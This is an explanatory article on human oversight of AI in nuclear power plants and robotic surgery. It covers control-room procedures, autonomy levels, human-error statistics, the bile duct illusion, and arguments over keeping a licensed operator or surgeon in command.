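# Human oversight of AI in nuclear power plants and surgery

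## How reactors and operations are run, and where a person sits in the loop

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping a qualified person in a position to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Nuclear power plants and operating rooms are two of the harder places to do this. One wrong action can release radioactive material or kill a patient, and in both fields engineers and practitioners propose AI as a way to reduce human error. Most of them add that a licensed operator or a surgeon will stay in charge, but critics doubt that this person can always provide the oversight required. Much of the disagreement depends on how the two workplaces run, such as how long someone has to review a recommendation before acting on it.

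### The control room

A crew working in shifts runs a nuclear plant from a central control room. In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates reactors, may operate the reactor. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a 2013 training text, describes a typical crew. A shift manager is responsible for the whole plant, and a unit supervisor directs one reactor. Two reactor operators work at the control panels. One does little except watch the reactor and make routine adjustments, while the other handles tests and anything else that would be a distraction. Unlicensed staff look after equipment elsewhere in the plant. A shift technical advisor, trained in reactor physics and thermodynamics, gives the crew an independent assessment when something goes wrong. That post and the current minimum number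 of licensed operators on shift, which the NRC set in 1983, were introduced after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. An operator who works fewer than seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in a quarter loses active status and needs at least 40 hours on shift under instruction to regain it.

The crew follows written procedures for most of its work. The operator circles a step, reads it, carries it out and strikes it through. Anyone who receives a spoken order repeats it back, and the person who gave it confirms. At most utilities, a second qualified operator must agree before anyone moves almost any control, a practice the industry calls peer checking. The rules are strictest for changes to the reactor's power. Operators may use only one method of changing it at a time, and a senior operator must supervise. If the reactor behaves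 abnormally, every licensed operator should act cautiously, which can include shutting it down by hand.

The control room also has hundreds of alarms. When a measured value passes its limit, a horn sounds and a labelled tile flashes. The operator silences the horn, reports the alarm to the supervisor, takes any immediate action, checks that no other alarm came in at the same moment, and acknowledges the alarm. Someone then follows the written procedure for that alarm, which includes checking a second instrument to see whether the alarm is genuine. After a sudden shutdown, so many alarms can arrive together that the crew drops this routine until the rate is manageable and looks for the few that indicate failing safety equipment. Even one faulty alarm that keeps repeating is a hazard, because people tend to assume that a new alarm is just the faulty one again.

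Much of a nuclear plant's automation needs no AI. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes this automation in layers. In the innermost layer, conventional controllers run routine processes, such as holding the water in a tank at a set level. A separate safety loop handles emergency shutdown, and the operators, with their screens and controls, complete the loop around both. Within the safety loop, the reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when measured values cross set limits, without waiting for anyone's approval. The NRC's 1996 guide, *Criteria for Safety Systems*, summarises the US design criteria, which require protection systems to be separate from control systems and to fail into a safe state. A broken controller should therefore not prevent a shutdown. A draft guide that the NRC issued in 2025 still relies on the same criteria.

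### The operating room

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by surgeons and engineers mostly from London hospitals, reduces an operation to an image and a manipulation, coordinated by a team. The team includes one or more surgeons, an anaesthetist, nurses and assistants. Until the 1980s the surgeon saw far more than anyone else because there was no room for others to look. Keyhole surgery changed that by putting a camera inside the patient and showing the picture on a screen, where the whole team can follow it. These images are now the main source of data for surgical AI, since hospitals record little else during an operation.

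In most robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. A machine with three or four arms copies those movements inside the patient, scaling them down and filtering out tremor. Engineers call this a leader–follower system, and the best known is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. The word "robot" is slightly misleading, because the instruments move only when the surgeon moves them. Robots for bone and brain surgery instead use scans taken beforehand to guide an instrument along a planned path or keep it within a virtual boundary.

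Surgical teams use checklists and briefings, much as reactor crews do, and the surgeon (sometimes the anaesthetist) has final responsibility for the patient. But the operating room has no equivalent of the reactor protection system. Shutting down a reactor makes it safer, although the core still needs cooling, whereas stopping a surgical robot halfway leaves a patient under anaesthetic with an unfinished operation that a person has to continue. A person's ability to stop the robot is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, even if they notice a problem in time.

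### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it or acts on it. Bye's nuclear example is software that filters a flood of alarms and advises the operators, who still analyze for themselves what has happened. In surgery, software can mark safe and dangerous zones on the camera image during gallbladder removal, while the surgeon decides where to cut.

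Under *supervisory control*, also called human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. The conventional controller that holds a tank level while operators monitor it works this way. Bye also outlines an AI version that would act on the plant directly, bypassing the control room, though operators could interrupt it. In surgery, the clearest case is the TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip replacement. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot mills the bone automatically while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

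*Full autonomy* means the machine needs no person. No commercial reactor runs this way. Bye thinks it might be acceptable where the worst accident would harm few people, such as with a nuclear battery in a satellite, a plant deep underground in a remote place, or one on the moon. For ordinary plants, he expects some human oversight to remain a requirement. The surgical equivalent would be a robot that removes a gallbladder without supervision. Researchers have tried autonomous gallbladder surgery only on organs taken from pigs, and *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on robotic kidney surgery, describes autonomous surgery as still largely confined to academic research.

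Usage varies, which causes some confusion. *Evolving surgical teams* applies "human in the loop" to nearly every robot now in clinical use, the da Vinci included, although a da Vinci under manual control makes no recommendation for the surgeon to approve. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, for the fiscal years 2023 to 2027, draws finer lines. Its level 1, "insight", covers AI that helps with optimisation or guidance without affecting plant safety or control. At level 2, "collaboration", AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. Level 3, "operation", is supervisory control, and level 4 is full autonomy. (Level 0 is no AI.)

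### Automation is not autonomy

Machines also differ in how they arrive at an action. In a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC define automation as a system that carries out a specific task by rules fixed in advance, and autonomy as a system's capacity to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

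The reactor protection system shows why automation needs to be distinguished from autonomy. It acts without human approval, but it is not autonomous, because engineers can list the limits that trigger it and test them one by one. An AI adviser may be able to produce an answer to a situation its designers never considered, yet have no power to act on it. The fact that plants already trust machines to act alone is therefore a poor argument for trusting an AI to do so.

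The line is not perfectly sharp, however. The NRC's strategic plan defines an autonomous system as one whose training on data determines both when it acts and what it does. Bye mentions a machine-learning controller that successfully held the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a classic controller could not be used. That controller is autonomous under the strategic plan's wording. It is harder to classify under the joint paper's wording because it has one narrow job and, according to Bye, such algorithms can to some extent be validated to give the same output for the same input. A learned component with a narrow job may be easier to check than the word "autonomy" suggests.

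### The regulators' four-region chart

The joint paper sorts nuclear uses of AI by how much a failure of the AI would matter and how much autonomy the AI has.

| | A person decides, with help from AI | The AI decides, with or without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three, such as AI that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

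In region three somebody can verify the output before acting on it. If an AI tool proposes a new maintenance schedule for an emergency pump, engineers can spend weeks on the proposal. They need to do it well, because an error that gets past them could seriously affect safety, and if several plants use the same tool they may all inherit the same error. (Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault that disables several safeguards, or several sites, at once.)

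Region four is the hardest because that check may not be possible in the time available. A person might be able to verify the AI's change to a control setting if given an afternoon, but plant operations don't allow that much time. Safety then depends on the AI working properly, or on sturdier equipment that limits the damage when it doesn't. The right-hand column includes supervised systems as well as unsupervised ones. A region-four system with an operator stays in region four unless the operator has enough time to check its output before it takes effect, which would move it into region three.

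The lower-risk regions need some care too, because an AI there can still raise risk indirectly. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and finds tasks to cut. The turbine is not a safety system, but with less maintenance it may trip more often. Each trip may shut down the reactor, so the protection system would have to work more often than its designers would like.

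The regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that the chart is not a claim about how to quantify the risk. An operator cannot use the chart to determine how many seconds are enough.

### Levels of autonomy in surgery

Surgeons and engineers rate the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale with one axis. The most common version, which Yang and colleagues proposed, runs from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy), according to the July 2026 review *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*. Lee and colleagues built a variant that starts at level 1 and used it to classify the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and December 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots.

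| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 (6%) | TSolution One |
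| 4, high autonomy | Carries out a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 | |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | 0 | |

The other two level 3 robots take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon still reviews the plan or action and decides whether the robot should execute it. The form of oversight can therefore change during a single operation. With the TSolution One, the surgeon is in the loop while reviewing the plan, then switches to supervisory control once the milling starts.

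These figures count robot models, not operations, so they don't show how often surgeons use each kind. Only 19 of the 49 models had clinical testing data, though these include all three at level 3. The levels also don't measure AI. The manufacturers of only two of the robots reported machine-learning features to the FDA, and three more robots were advertised as having them. The TSolution One was in neither group. Much of what surgeons call autonomy is closer to what nuclear regulators call automation. The scale also leaves out the seriousness of a failure, which the vertical axis of the nuclear chart shows. Harvesting hair and milling a hip are both at level 3, for example. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and write that risk ultimately depends on the procedure.

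No newer full count seems to exist. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review of August 2026, still treats the 49 as the most rigorous mapping, and *The robotic PIANO*, from October 2026, cites the same period. By the end of 2025 the FDA had cleared two more robots, Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, as Alexander (2025) reported in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*. Medtronic (2026) announced Hugo's first commercial operation in the United States in February. Both robots belong to families that a surgeon drives from a console, so they would presumably add to the level 1 count.

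People disagree about the labels. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", arguing that every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control and so has no autonomy. By contrast, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, assign level 4 autonomy to robotic bone milling and to laser eye surgery, in which the laser reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set it up. They also consider pacemakers and implanted defibrillators to be level 5 "in all but name", because these act on the patient for years with no clinician involved.

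The disagreement is mostly about words. All three would presumably accept that a surgeon approves the milling plan, the robot cuts, and the surgeon watches. *The robotic PIANO* sensibly proposes stating the level separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The milling robot scores high on carrying out the action and much lower on choosing it. Gumbs and colleagues are right that medicine already accepts machines that act on tissue by themselves. But the machines in their surgical examples follow a programme, as they say, and experience with them does not carry over easily to a system that has learned its behaviour from data.

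### Slips, mistakes and latent errors

People in both settings make more than one kind of error, and a safeguard against one kind can be useless against another. In a *slip*, a person intends the right action but carries it out badly, as when an operator turns the switch next to the intended one. A *mistake* is a wrong intention carried out as planned, as when a surgeon cuts the main bile duct believing it to be the small duct of the gallbladder. Peer checking is good at catching slips because a second person can compare the action with the procedure. It is less effective against mistakes if both people misunderstand the situation in the same way.

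A *latent error* happens earlier and stays hidden until something exposes it, as when a maintenance team leaves a valve in the wrong position weeks before anyone needs it. Bye points out that AI used away from the control room could cause such errors. If engineers use AI to design a plant and one of the model's assumptions does not hold, the flaw may surface years later, leaving operators who had no part in the design to deal with it.

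## The case for AI: people make errors that machines might prevent

The argument for AI starts from these slips, mistakes and latent errors. People cause much of the harm in both fields, and decades of training, procedures and checklists have reduced that harm but not eliminated it. Machines do not get tired or distracted and can process far more data than people can, so giving a crew or a surgeon an AI assistant should reduce harm.

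AI could help prevent errors even if it doesn't outperform experts. An assistant that misses half the dangers a surgeon would notice could still be worth having if it picks up some that the surgeon would miss and doesn't raise so many false alarms that the surgeon stops paying attention. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, a review from the University of Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory, concludes that machine learning can be useful against human error across safety-critical industries. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) are similarly hopeful in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, although they think progress depends on richer data, more transparent algorithms and rigorous validation.

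### Error shares in nuclear plants

Xiao and colleagues attribute 50% to 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry. An often-quoted figure in nuclear training is that people cause 80% of events and equipment failures cause the other 20%. It appears in *Human Performance Improvement (HPI) Overview* (2016), a set of slides from the Gulf Nuclear Energy Infrastructure Institute, and in Riddle's *Administrative Controls*, which takes it from a 2009 handbook by the US Department of Energy. The percentage alone is hard to use because an "event" could be anything from a mislabelled valve to a damaged core. Riddle also quotes a narrower figure, based on operating records, that people caused three of every four significant events in the commercial nuclear industry between 1995 and 1999. Even this figure is a count of events, not of injuries or releases of radiation.

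The 80% also covers much more than operators' errors. Both GNEII and Riddle attribute only 30% of it to the individual who touched the equipment, and the other 70% to latent organisational weaknesses, such as a poor work process or a hidden equipment flaw that makes an error likely. Individuals therefore account for about 24% of all events (30% of 80%) and organisations for 56%. An AI assistant that stops an operator from turning the wrong switch can reduce only the 24%. To reduce the 56%, a plant would have to use AI elsewhere, for example in writing procedures or planning maintenance, where it can also create latent errors.

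The share was far lower in South Korea, where human error caused 14% of unplanned reactor shutdowns over a recent decade. This is compatible with the American figure, which covers significant events rather than shutdowns. A failed pump or sensor can shut down a reactor without anyone having made a mistake that day, whereas people who investigate a significant event presumably look further back for decisions that contributed to it.

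Plants also estimate the human contribution to accidents that have not happened. Their risk models calculate core damage frequency, which is how often a reactor is expected to have an accident that damages its core. Gertman, Hallbert and colleagues (2002), in *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, a study for the NRC, describe results for pressurised water reactors. After a large leak, emergency pumps first draw water from a tank, then have to switch to water collected at the bottom of the containment building. This switchover accounted for 1% to 16% of the core damage frequency, with an average of 6%. Another emergency action, cooling the core by pumping water in and releasing it through relief valves, averaged 4%. Some individual actions played a part in up to 40% of the core damage frequency. These percentages cannot simply be added together,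 because one modelled accident can include several human failures.

A related NRC review used 37 events at real plants from the agency's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which identifies events that made core damage more likely. This sample is useful for learning how people contribute to serious trouble, but it contains no information about how often they do the same tasks correctly.

### Error shares in surgery

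Suliburk, Buck and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events*, followed 5,365 operations over six months at three hospitals affiliated with Baylor College of Medicine. They recorded 188 adverse events, such as infections, unexpected bleeding and deaths. Surgeons discussed each case at a weekly meeting and agreed on which errors, if any, had contributed. They found human error in 106 cases (56%).

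Those 106 cases contained 192 errors. About half were cognitive errors, in which someone failed to recognise a problem, was not paying attention, forgot something, or reasoned badly about a diagnosis or treatment. Only 37 were technical errors, and some of these had a cognitive cause. In one case, a telephone call in the operating room probably led the surgeon to make a serious technical error. These findings support the case for AI, since software that monitors surgery and gives reminders is easier to build than software that performs surgery. But the surgeons were judging cases from their own departments, and they already knew the outcomes, which tends to make errors look more obvious than they were.

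Counts of surgical harm vary widely with the method. Duclos, Frits and Iannaccone (2024), in *Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings*, examined the records of 1,009 surgical patients at 11 US hospitals and found adverse events in 38%, compared with 3.4% in the Baylor study. They considered nearly 60% of the events potentially preventable. The similarity to Baylor's 56% means little, because the two teams found very different amounts of harm and human error does not cause every preventable event.

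*The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* covers 2,563 near misses and adverse events at one hospital. Staff reported 4,346 causes for these incidents and classed 68% as human, 23% as organisational and 2% as technical. Software that recognises anatomy would not address the most common single cause, failure to follow a standard procedure (16%), or communication problems (11%).

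### The dispute over deaths from medical error

Makary and Daniel (2016) gave a much more dramatic figure in *Medical error*. They estimated that medical error kills 251,454 people a year in US hospitals, which would make it the country's third leading cause of death. They averaged four estimates of the share of hospital admissions that end in a preventable death (0.38%, 0.62%, 0.71% and 1.13%) and multiplied the result, 0.71%, by the 35.4 million US admissions in 2013. They thought the true number was higher, because their sources left out deaths outside hospital and undocumented errors.

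In *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) argue convincingly that the estimate is very likely wrong. Three of its four sources had found only 9, 12 and 14 deaths, so a large part of the national estimate rests on 35 people. Those studies were designed to measure harm from medical care and had no stated method for deciding whether an error had caused a death. For example, a patient dying of sepsis might also get a rash from an antibiotic that staff should have known to avoid, which is a preventable error but not the cause of death.

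The fourth source was HealthGrades, a company that markets quality ratings. It attributed deaths to conditions that patients acquired in hospital, such as infections, although the patients most likely to acquire them were already more likely to die. Makary and Daniel then applied the average to all admissions, including those for childbirth, the most common reason for a hospital stay, which the underlying studies barely covered.

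About 700,000 people die in US hospitals each year, so the estimate implies that error causes more than a third of those deaths. Doctors who review deaths one at a time usually attribute far fewer to error. In the largest such study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, reviewers judged that 3.6% of deaths had at least an even chance of being avoidable, which would mean roughly 25,000 a year in the United States. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) pooled eight studies covering 12,503 deaths and estimated that 3.1% were preventable, which would mean about 22,000 a year. Only around 7,000 of these would be patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months.

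The reviews have weaknesses too. Autopsies are rare, so reviewers can miss a wrong diagnosis, and estimates vary widely. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that 6% to 27% of hospital deaths are potentially preventable. Still, a number in the tens of thousands seems much better supported than 250,000. Both numbers cover all hospital care, including drug errors on the wards, so neither estimates how many deaths AI could prevent in an operating room.

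### The bile duct illusion

Gallbladder removal is probably the best surgical example for proponents of AI. The surgeon must cut the cystic duct, the small tube connecting the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and leave the main duct intact. Way, Stewart and colleagues analysed 252 keyhole operations in which the surgeon had injured a major bile duct (*Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, 2003). They used operative notes, X-rays and, in 22 cases, unedited video. They traced 97% of the injuries primarily to a visual illusion and found faulty technique in only 3%.

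In the most common pattern (61% of cases), the gallbladder was stuck to the main duct and hid the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the main duct seemed to run straight into it, as the cystic duct should. Clearing away the surrounding tissue strengthened the illusion because the main duct then moved with the gallbladder. The surgeon then deliberately cut the main duct, mistaking it for the cystic duct. In the videos, these surgeons dissected cleanly and caused little bleeding.

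Once surgeons had decided which duct they were looking at, contrary evidence rarely changed their minds. In 75% of cases the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury. Some saw an extra duct and took it for a harmless anatomical variation. In 33 cases the surgeon switched to open surgery because it was hard to see, but discovered the injury in only six. Surgeons took a routine X-ray of the bile ducts in 60 operations, and 43 of these images showed the injury, but the surgeons interpreted only nine correctly. When they took an X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases.

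This kind of error comes from misidentifying anatomy rather than from poor manual skill, and AI can learn to recognise anatomy from labelled images. The camera already supplies the images. Software that assesses each image afresh is also unaffected by earlier decisions, so it might flag the main duct after the surgeon has stopped questioning which duct it is. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, describe systems that highlight ducts, warn when an instrument approaches a dangerous area, or prompt the surgeon to pause and confirm the critical view of safety. To obtain this view, the surgeon should clear the tissue around the ducts, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder before cutting any duct or artery.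 Cosma and colleagues found no study showing that such AI had reduced injuries.

The 97% figure partly reflects how Way and colleagues defined misperception. They counted any case in which a surgeon deliberately cut one duct believing it was another, so nearly every case of mistaken identity qualified by definition. One could also call it poor judgement to cut before completing the critical view. They studied only operations that ended in injury, so nobody knows how often surgeons experience the same illusion and see through it.

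They also suspected that the loss of touch was the most important reason keyhole surgery encourages the illusion. Software that analyses the camera image also lacks touch and cannot see a duct that is completely hidden. It also depends partly on surgeons' perception, because it learns from images that people have labelled, and Cosma and colleagues note that those people disagree. AI seems most promising where the clue is visible but the surgeon overlooks it. The upper part of the severed main duct came into view in eight of the videos, and in four of those the surgeon did not notice it.

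### What training leaves over, and what a machine could add

Training has not solved the problem of bile duct injuries, which strengthens the case for adding AI. Way and colleagues estimated the rate at about 1 in 1,000 operations and thought this might be close to the limit of human performance. They expected some benefit from teaching surgeons where the illusion occurs, but noted that in other high-risk occupations, training has had disappointing and short-lived effects on biases of this kind. They called technology "a more likely source of help", but they meant a simpler way than X-rays to locate the ducts, not AI.

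Five years later, Hugh (2008) found in *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury* that the many proposed methods of prevention had little discernible effect on published injury rates. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* still describes the rate of major injuries as consistent after three decades. Cosma and colleagues cite recent large series with major injury rates of 0.15% to 0.36%. Surgeons now operate on more inflamed gallbladders, so a flat rate could hide some improvement. In surgery more generally, Suliburk and colleagues saw little change in error-related harm since 2000 and warned of "checklist burnout", in which staff stop taking checklists seriously because there are so many.

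Machines have a clear advantage over people in stamina and in the volume of data they can process. The APR1400, a Korean reactor design, has 82 procedures for abnormal events, with 224 sub-procedures in total. Operators have to work out which one applies from alarms and readings that may have changed only slightly, whereas software can compare all the readings with all the procedures at once. Xiao and colleagues also suggest that AI could monitor the operators, using data from wearable sensors to detect fatigue or overload before it leads to an error.

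Staffing is another argument for AI. Designers of small modular reactors want one reduced crew to run several units, which is hard to do without more automation or AI. This argument is mainly about cost and can conflict with the safety argument. An AI assistant added to a full crew is an extra check, but if the owner then removes two operators, the plant also loses the checks they made on their colleagues' work.

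Hospitals face a similar choice. BMJ Group's *Adverse events affect over 1 in 3 surgery patients, US study finds* (2024) lists possible reasons for continuing harm, including inadequate nurse staffing and a failure to use technology that could detect adverse events in real time. *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions* criticises safety programmes that leave frontline staff responsible for preventing harm without fixing the shortage of nurses. Software could monitor every patient's vital signs on an understaffed ward, but staff would still have to respond at the bedside.

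### From an error share to a net gain

The share of events caused by human error depends on how often equipment fails as well as how often people make errors. It therefore doesn't measure how error-prone people are, and it is easy to misread as the amount of harm that AI could remove. Suppose a plant has 50 events caused by people and 50 caused by equipment. If better pumps reduce the equipment events to 20, the human share rises from 50% to 71%, even though the operators make as many errors as before.

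Engineers measure this with the *human error probability*, which is the number of times people do a task wrongly divided by the number of opportunities to do it. If operators set a valve incorrectly 3 times in 1,000 attempts, the probability is 0.003. The number of opportunities is hard to determine because plants record errors but seldom record every valve that someone set correctly. Brookhaven National Laboratory therefore used the experience of licensed senior operators to estimate how often people handle particular valves and pumps.

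NRC training slides divide *human reliability analysis* into three steps: identifying likely errors, adding them to a model of the plant's overall risk, and estimating their probabilities. If an AI tool halves the probability of error in a task, the reduction in the plant's overall risk depends on how much that task contributes to it.

To estimate what AI would do to total harm, multiply the share of harm due to human error by the fraction of those errors that AI prevents, then subtract the harm from new failures that AI adds:

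*net reduction = (error share × fraction prevented) − added failures*

If human error causes 50% of the harm and AI prevents 40% of it, harm falls by 20%. If AI also causes failures equal to 5% of the original harm, the net reduction is 15%. This is worth having, but it is much less than the 50% a careless reader might infer from the error share. The table varies the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative except the 80% and 24%, which are the nuclear shares above.

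| Error share | Fraction prevented | Added failures | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| 80% (all human error) | 40% | 5% | 27% |
| 24% (individuals only) | 40% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The fraction prevented depends on people as well as on the AI. If software flags 80% of dangerous moments and surgeons heed half the warnings, it prevents 40% of the errors. Suppose instead that surgeons responded to warnings as poorly as they read the routine X-rays in the bile duct study, where they got 9 out of 43 right. The same software would then prevent about 17% of the errors, and the net reduction would fall from 15% to roughly 3%. (This is pessimistic, since an explicit warning is harder to overlook than a shadow on an X-ray.)

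Errors introduced by AI matter most where harm is already rare. At 1 injury per 1,000 operations, 100,000 gallbladder removals produce 100 injuries, of which illusions cause about 97. Preventing 40% of those would spare about 39 patients. But the software would cause as many injuries as it prevented if it misled a surgeon into causing one in every 2,600 operations, for instance by marking the main duct as safe to cut.

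### Bad design and unrecorded saves

Critics of the argument object to the term "human error". Xiao and colleagues, despite their optimism about AI, write that the term tends to obscure how systems fail. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. The accident is a standard example of human error because the operators did not realise this and made it worse, but the control panel had given them unclear signals about the valve. An AI relying on the same signals might have made the same mistake, or it might have noticed that the falling coolant pressure was inconsistent with a closed valve. A clearer valve indicator would have been a simpler solution than a better operator or an AI.

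Given this objection, a plant or hospital should compare AI with alternatives such as a redesigned panel, a clearer procedure or another nurse, rather than with doing nothing. The errors can still cause harm, and AI might still catch them.

Another problem is that accident records include people's failures but leave out most of the accidents they prevented. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* describes a study that tried to observe both. Trained observers watched 243 operations to correct the main heart arteries in children, performed by 21 surgeons at 16 UK hospitals. They counted as major any failure likely to threaten the patient's life "if left uncompensated". Major failures were common, but a record of deaths would not include those that teams corrected in time.

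The calculation above therefore omits accidents that people prevented without anyone recording it. Suppose there are 300 of these for every 100 recorded accidents. If AI made people slightly less attentive or replaced some of them, and 5% of the 300 were no longer prevented, the 15 extra accidents would cancel the 15% net reduction. The 300 is an invented number, and neither industry keeps the records needed to replace it with a real one.

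## The case for keeping a qualified person in command

Supporters of keeping a licensed operator or a surgeon in command accept that people make errors. They argue that someone must be there in situations the machine's designers misjudged, and that a person adds protection because people and machines fail in different ways. They also want someone who can answer for the outcome, and they think some of the choices are not technical.

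The weak version of this position is that a person should be able to stop the machine, which supervisory control allows. The strong version is that a person should approve each consequential act before it happens, which requires a human in the loop. An argument for the weak version may not support the strong one. For example, the ability to stop a bone-milling robot is valuable even if nobody wants the surgeon to approve every pass of the cutter.

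### When the design assumptions fail

Andreas Bye works on the Halden project, an international research programme based in Norway that studies how people run complex plants. In *Human Success*, Bye (2024) argues that designers might as well make a system completely autonomous if they can predict every critical situation and how it will end, but that they have to include a person if they can't guarantee this. By 2026 he had concluded that some design assumptions will always fail, "so humans must be in the loop".

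Bye's main example is the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. The flight-control software worked as designed, but a faulty instrument gave it wrong input. Bye proposes warning the pilots and letting them take over without having to fight the automation, instead of having designers try to anticipate every such input. The crashes are good evidence that design assumptions fail, but weaker evidence that people can prevent an accident when they do, since both aircraft had pilots and everyone on board died.

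Bye also describes experiments in the Halden control-room simulator. Emergency procedures mostly cover one failure at a time, so the researchers gave crews two in quick succession. A ruptured tube let reactor coolant leak into the steam circuit, and then the steam generators lost their water supply. The crews had trouble choosing the right procedure, or leaving one they knew was wrong, but some succeeded.

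The best example from a real plant is Fukushima Daini in Japan, which has four reactors. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 left three of them unable to pass their heat to the sea, according to *Nuclear Emergency Management System reflecting Lessons Learned at Fukushima Daini NPS*. Kawamura et al. (2016) add that the pumps of the emergency core-cooling systems stopped working too. The crew kept injecting water from storage tanks while colleagues looked for a way to restore cooling.

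*The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* reports that survey teams found only one of the eight heat exchanger buildings undamaged, the one at reactor 3. The teams proposed sharing reactor 3's power supply with the other three reactors, which looked like the quickest repair. Naohiro Masuda, the site superintendent, refused because this might overload the one cooling system that still worked. Instead, he had power cables run from a waste-processing building 800 metres away. Workers laid 9 kilometres of cable weighing about 45 tonnes, a job that would normally take 20 people with construction equipment a month. All the reactors were in cold shutdown within four days.

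The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a US industry body, concluded that plants must also prepare for accidents beyond those they were designed to withstand. INPO (2012) found that neither the plant's owner nor the wider industry had been ready for such conditions. Daini supports Bye's argument well, because people improvised a repair after the installed equipment had failed, but they still had some electricity. People were also in command at neighbouring Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactor cores melted.

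The evidence for surgery comes from a study that counted failures in children's heart operations. Major failures were common, and the study suggests that surgical teams do recover from serious trouble. It doesn't establish how many of these problems lay outside the team's procedures or equipment, so it supports Bye's argument less directly than the single rescue at Daini does.

*Evolving surgical teams* makes a similar argument about the future. It predicts that AI that learns from data will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and operations that nobody has performed before. Better systems could prove this prediction wrong.

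### Three Mile Island

The standard counterexample is Three Mile Island, where operators overrode a safety system that was working. As coolant escaped through a stuck valve, emergency pumps came on to replace it, but the operators cut back the flow because they feared adding too much water. According to Time's *Human error is to blame*, investigators criticised them for paying "undue attention" to this danger and for refusing to believe instruments that showed the core getting dangerously hot. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators' decisions turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one.

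The commission also found that poor training had left the operators unprepared and that equipment failures had helped mislead them. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* gives the view of someone on shift at another American plant eighteen months earlier. That crew had also turned off the emergency pumps early in a similar event, because "we were told to do it that way".

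Defenders of human command can fairly blame Three Mile Island on a bad assumption by designers and trainers, but doing so weakens their own argument. Operators learn the plant from the people who designed it and wrote its procedures, so a qualified person can miss the same problems as the machine.

At Daini, the equipment had obviously failed, and the crew had days to replace its functions. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were working correctly, but the crew thought the pumps were making things worse. Human command is most useful when a machine has clearly failed and most dangerous when the machine is acting correctly but the operator thinks it isn't. Operators can use an override well only if they know which situation they are in.

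Bye raises the same problem when he asks whether there can be human oversight "without human insight". He doesn't expect anyone to be able to explain an AI's inner workings to its users, but he thinks a system might be able to give the reasons for its conclusions. An operator could then at least compare those reasons with the state of the plant.

Three Mile Island also complicates the weak claim, because the operators caused the damage by using their power to stop a machine. A plant could reasonably let operators switch off an AI controller at any time while making it much harder to switch off emergency cooling.

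### A second, different judge

Nuclear plants use several independent layers of defence so that safety never depends on one alone. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) expect this principle to apply to AI too. A person seems to be a good extra layer because people and AI systems tend to fail for different reasons. The regulators also wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify an AI component's probability of failure, which makes it hard to justify relying on the AI alone.

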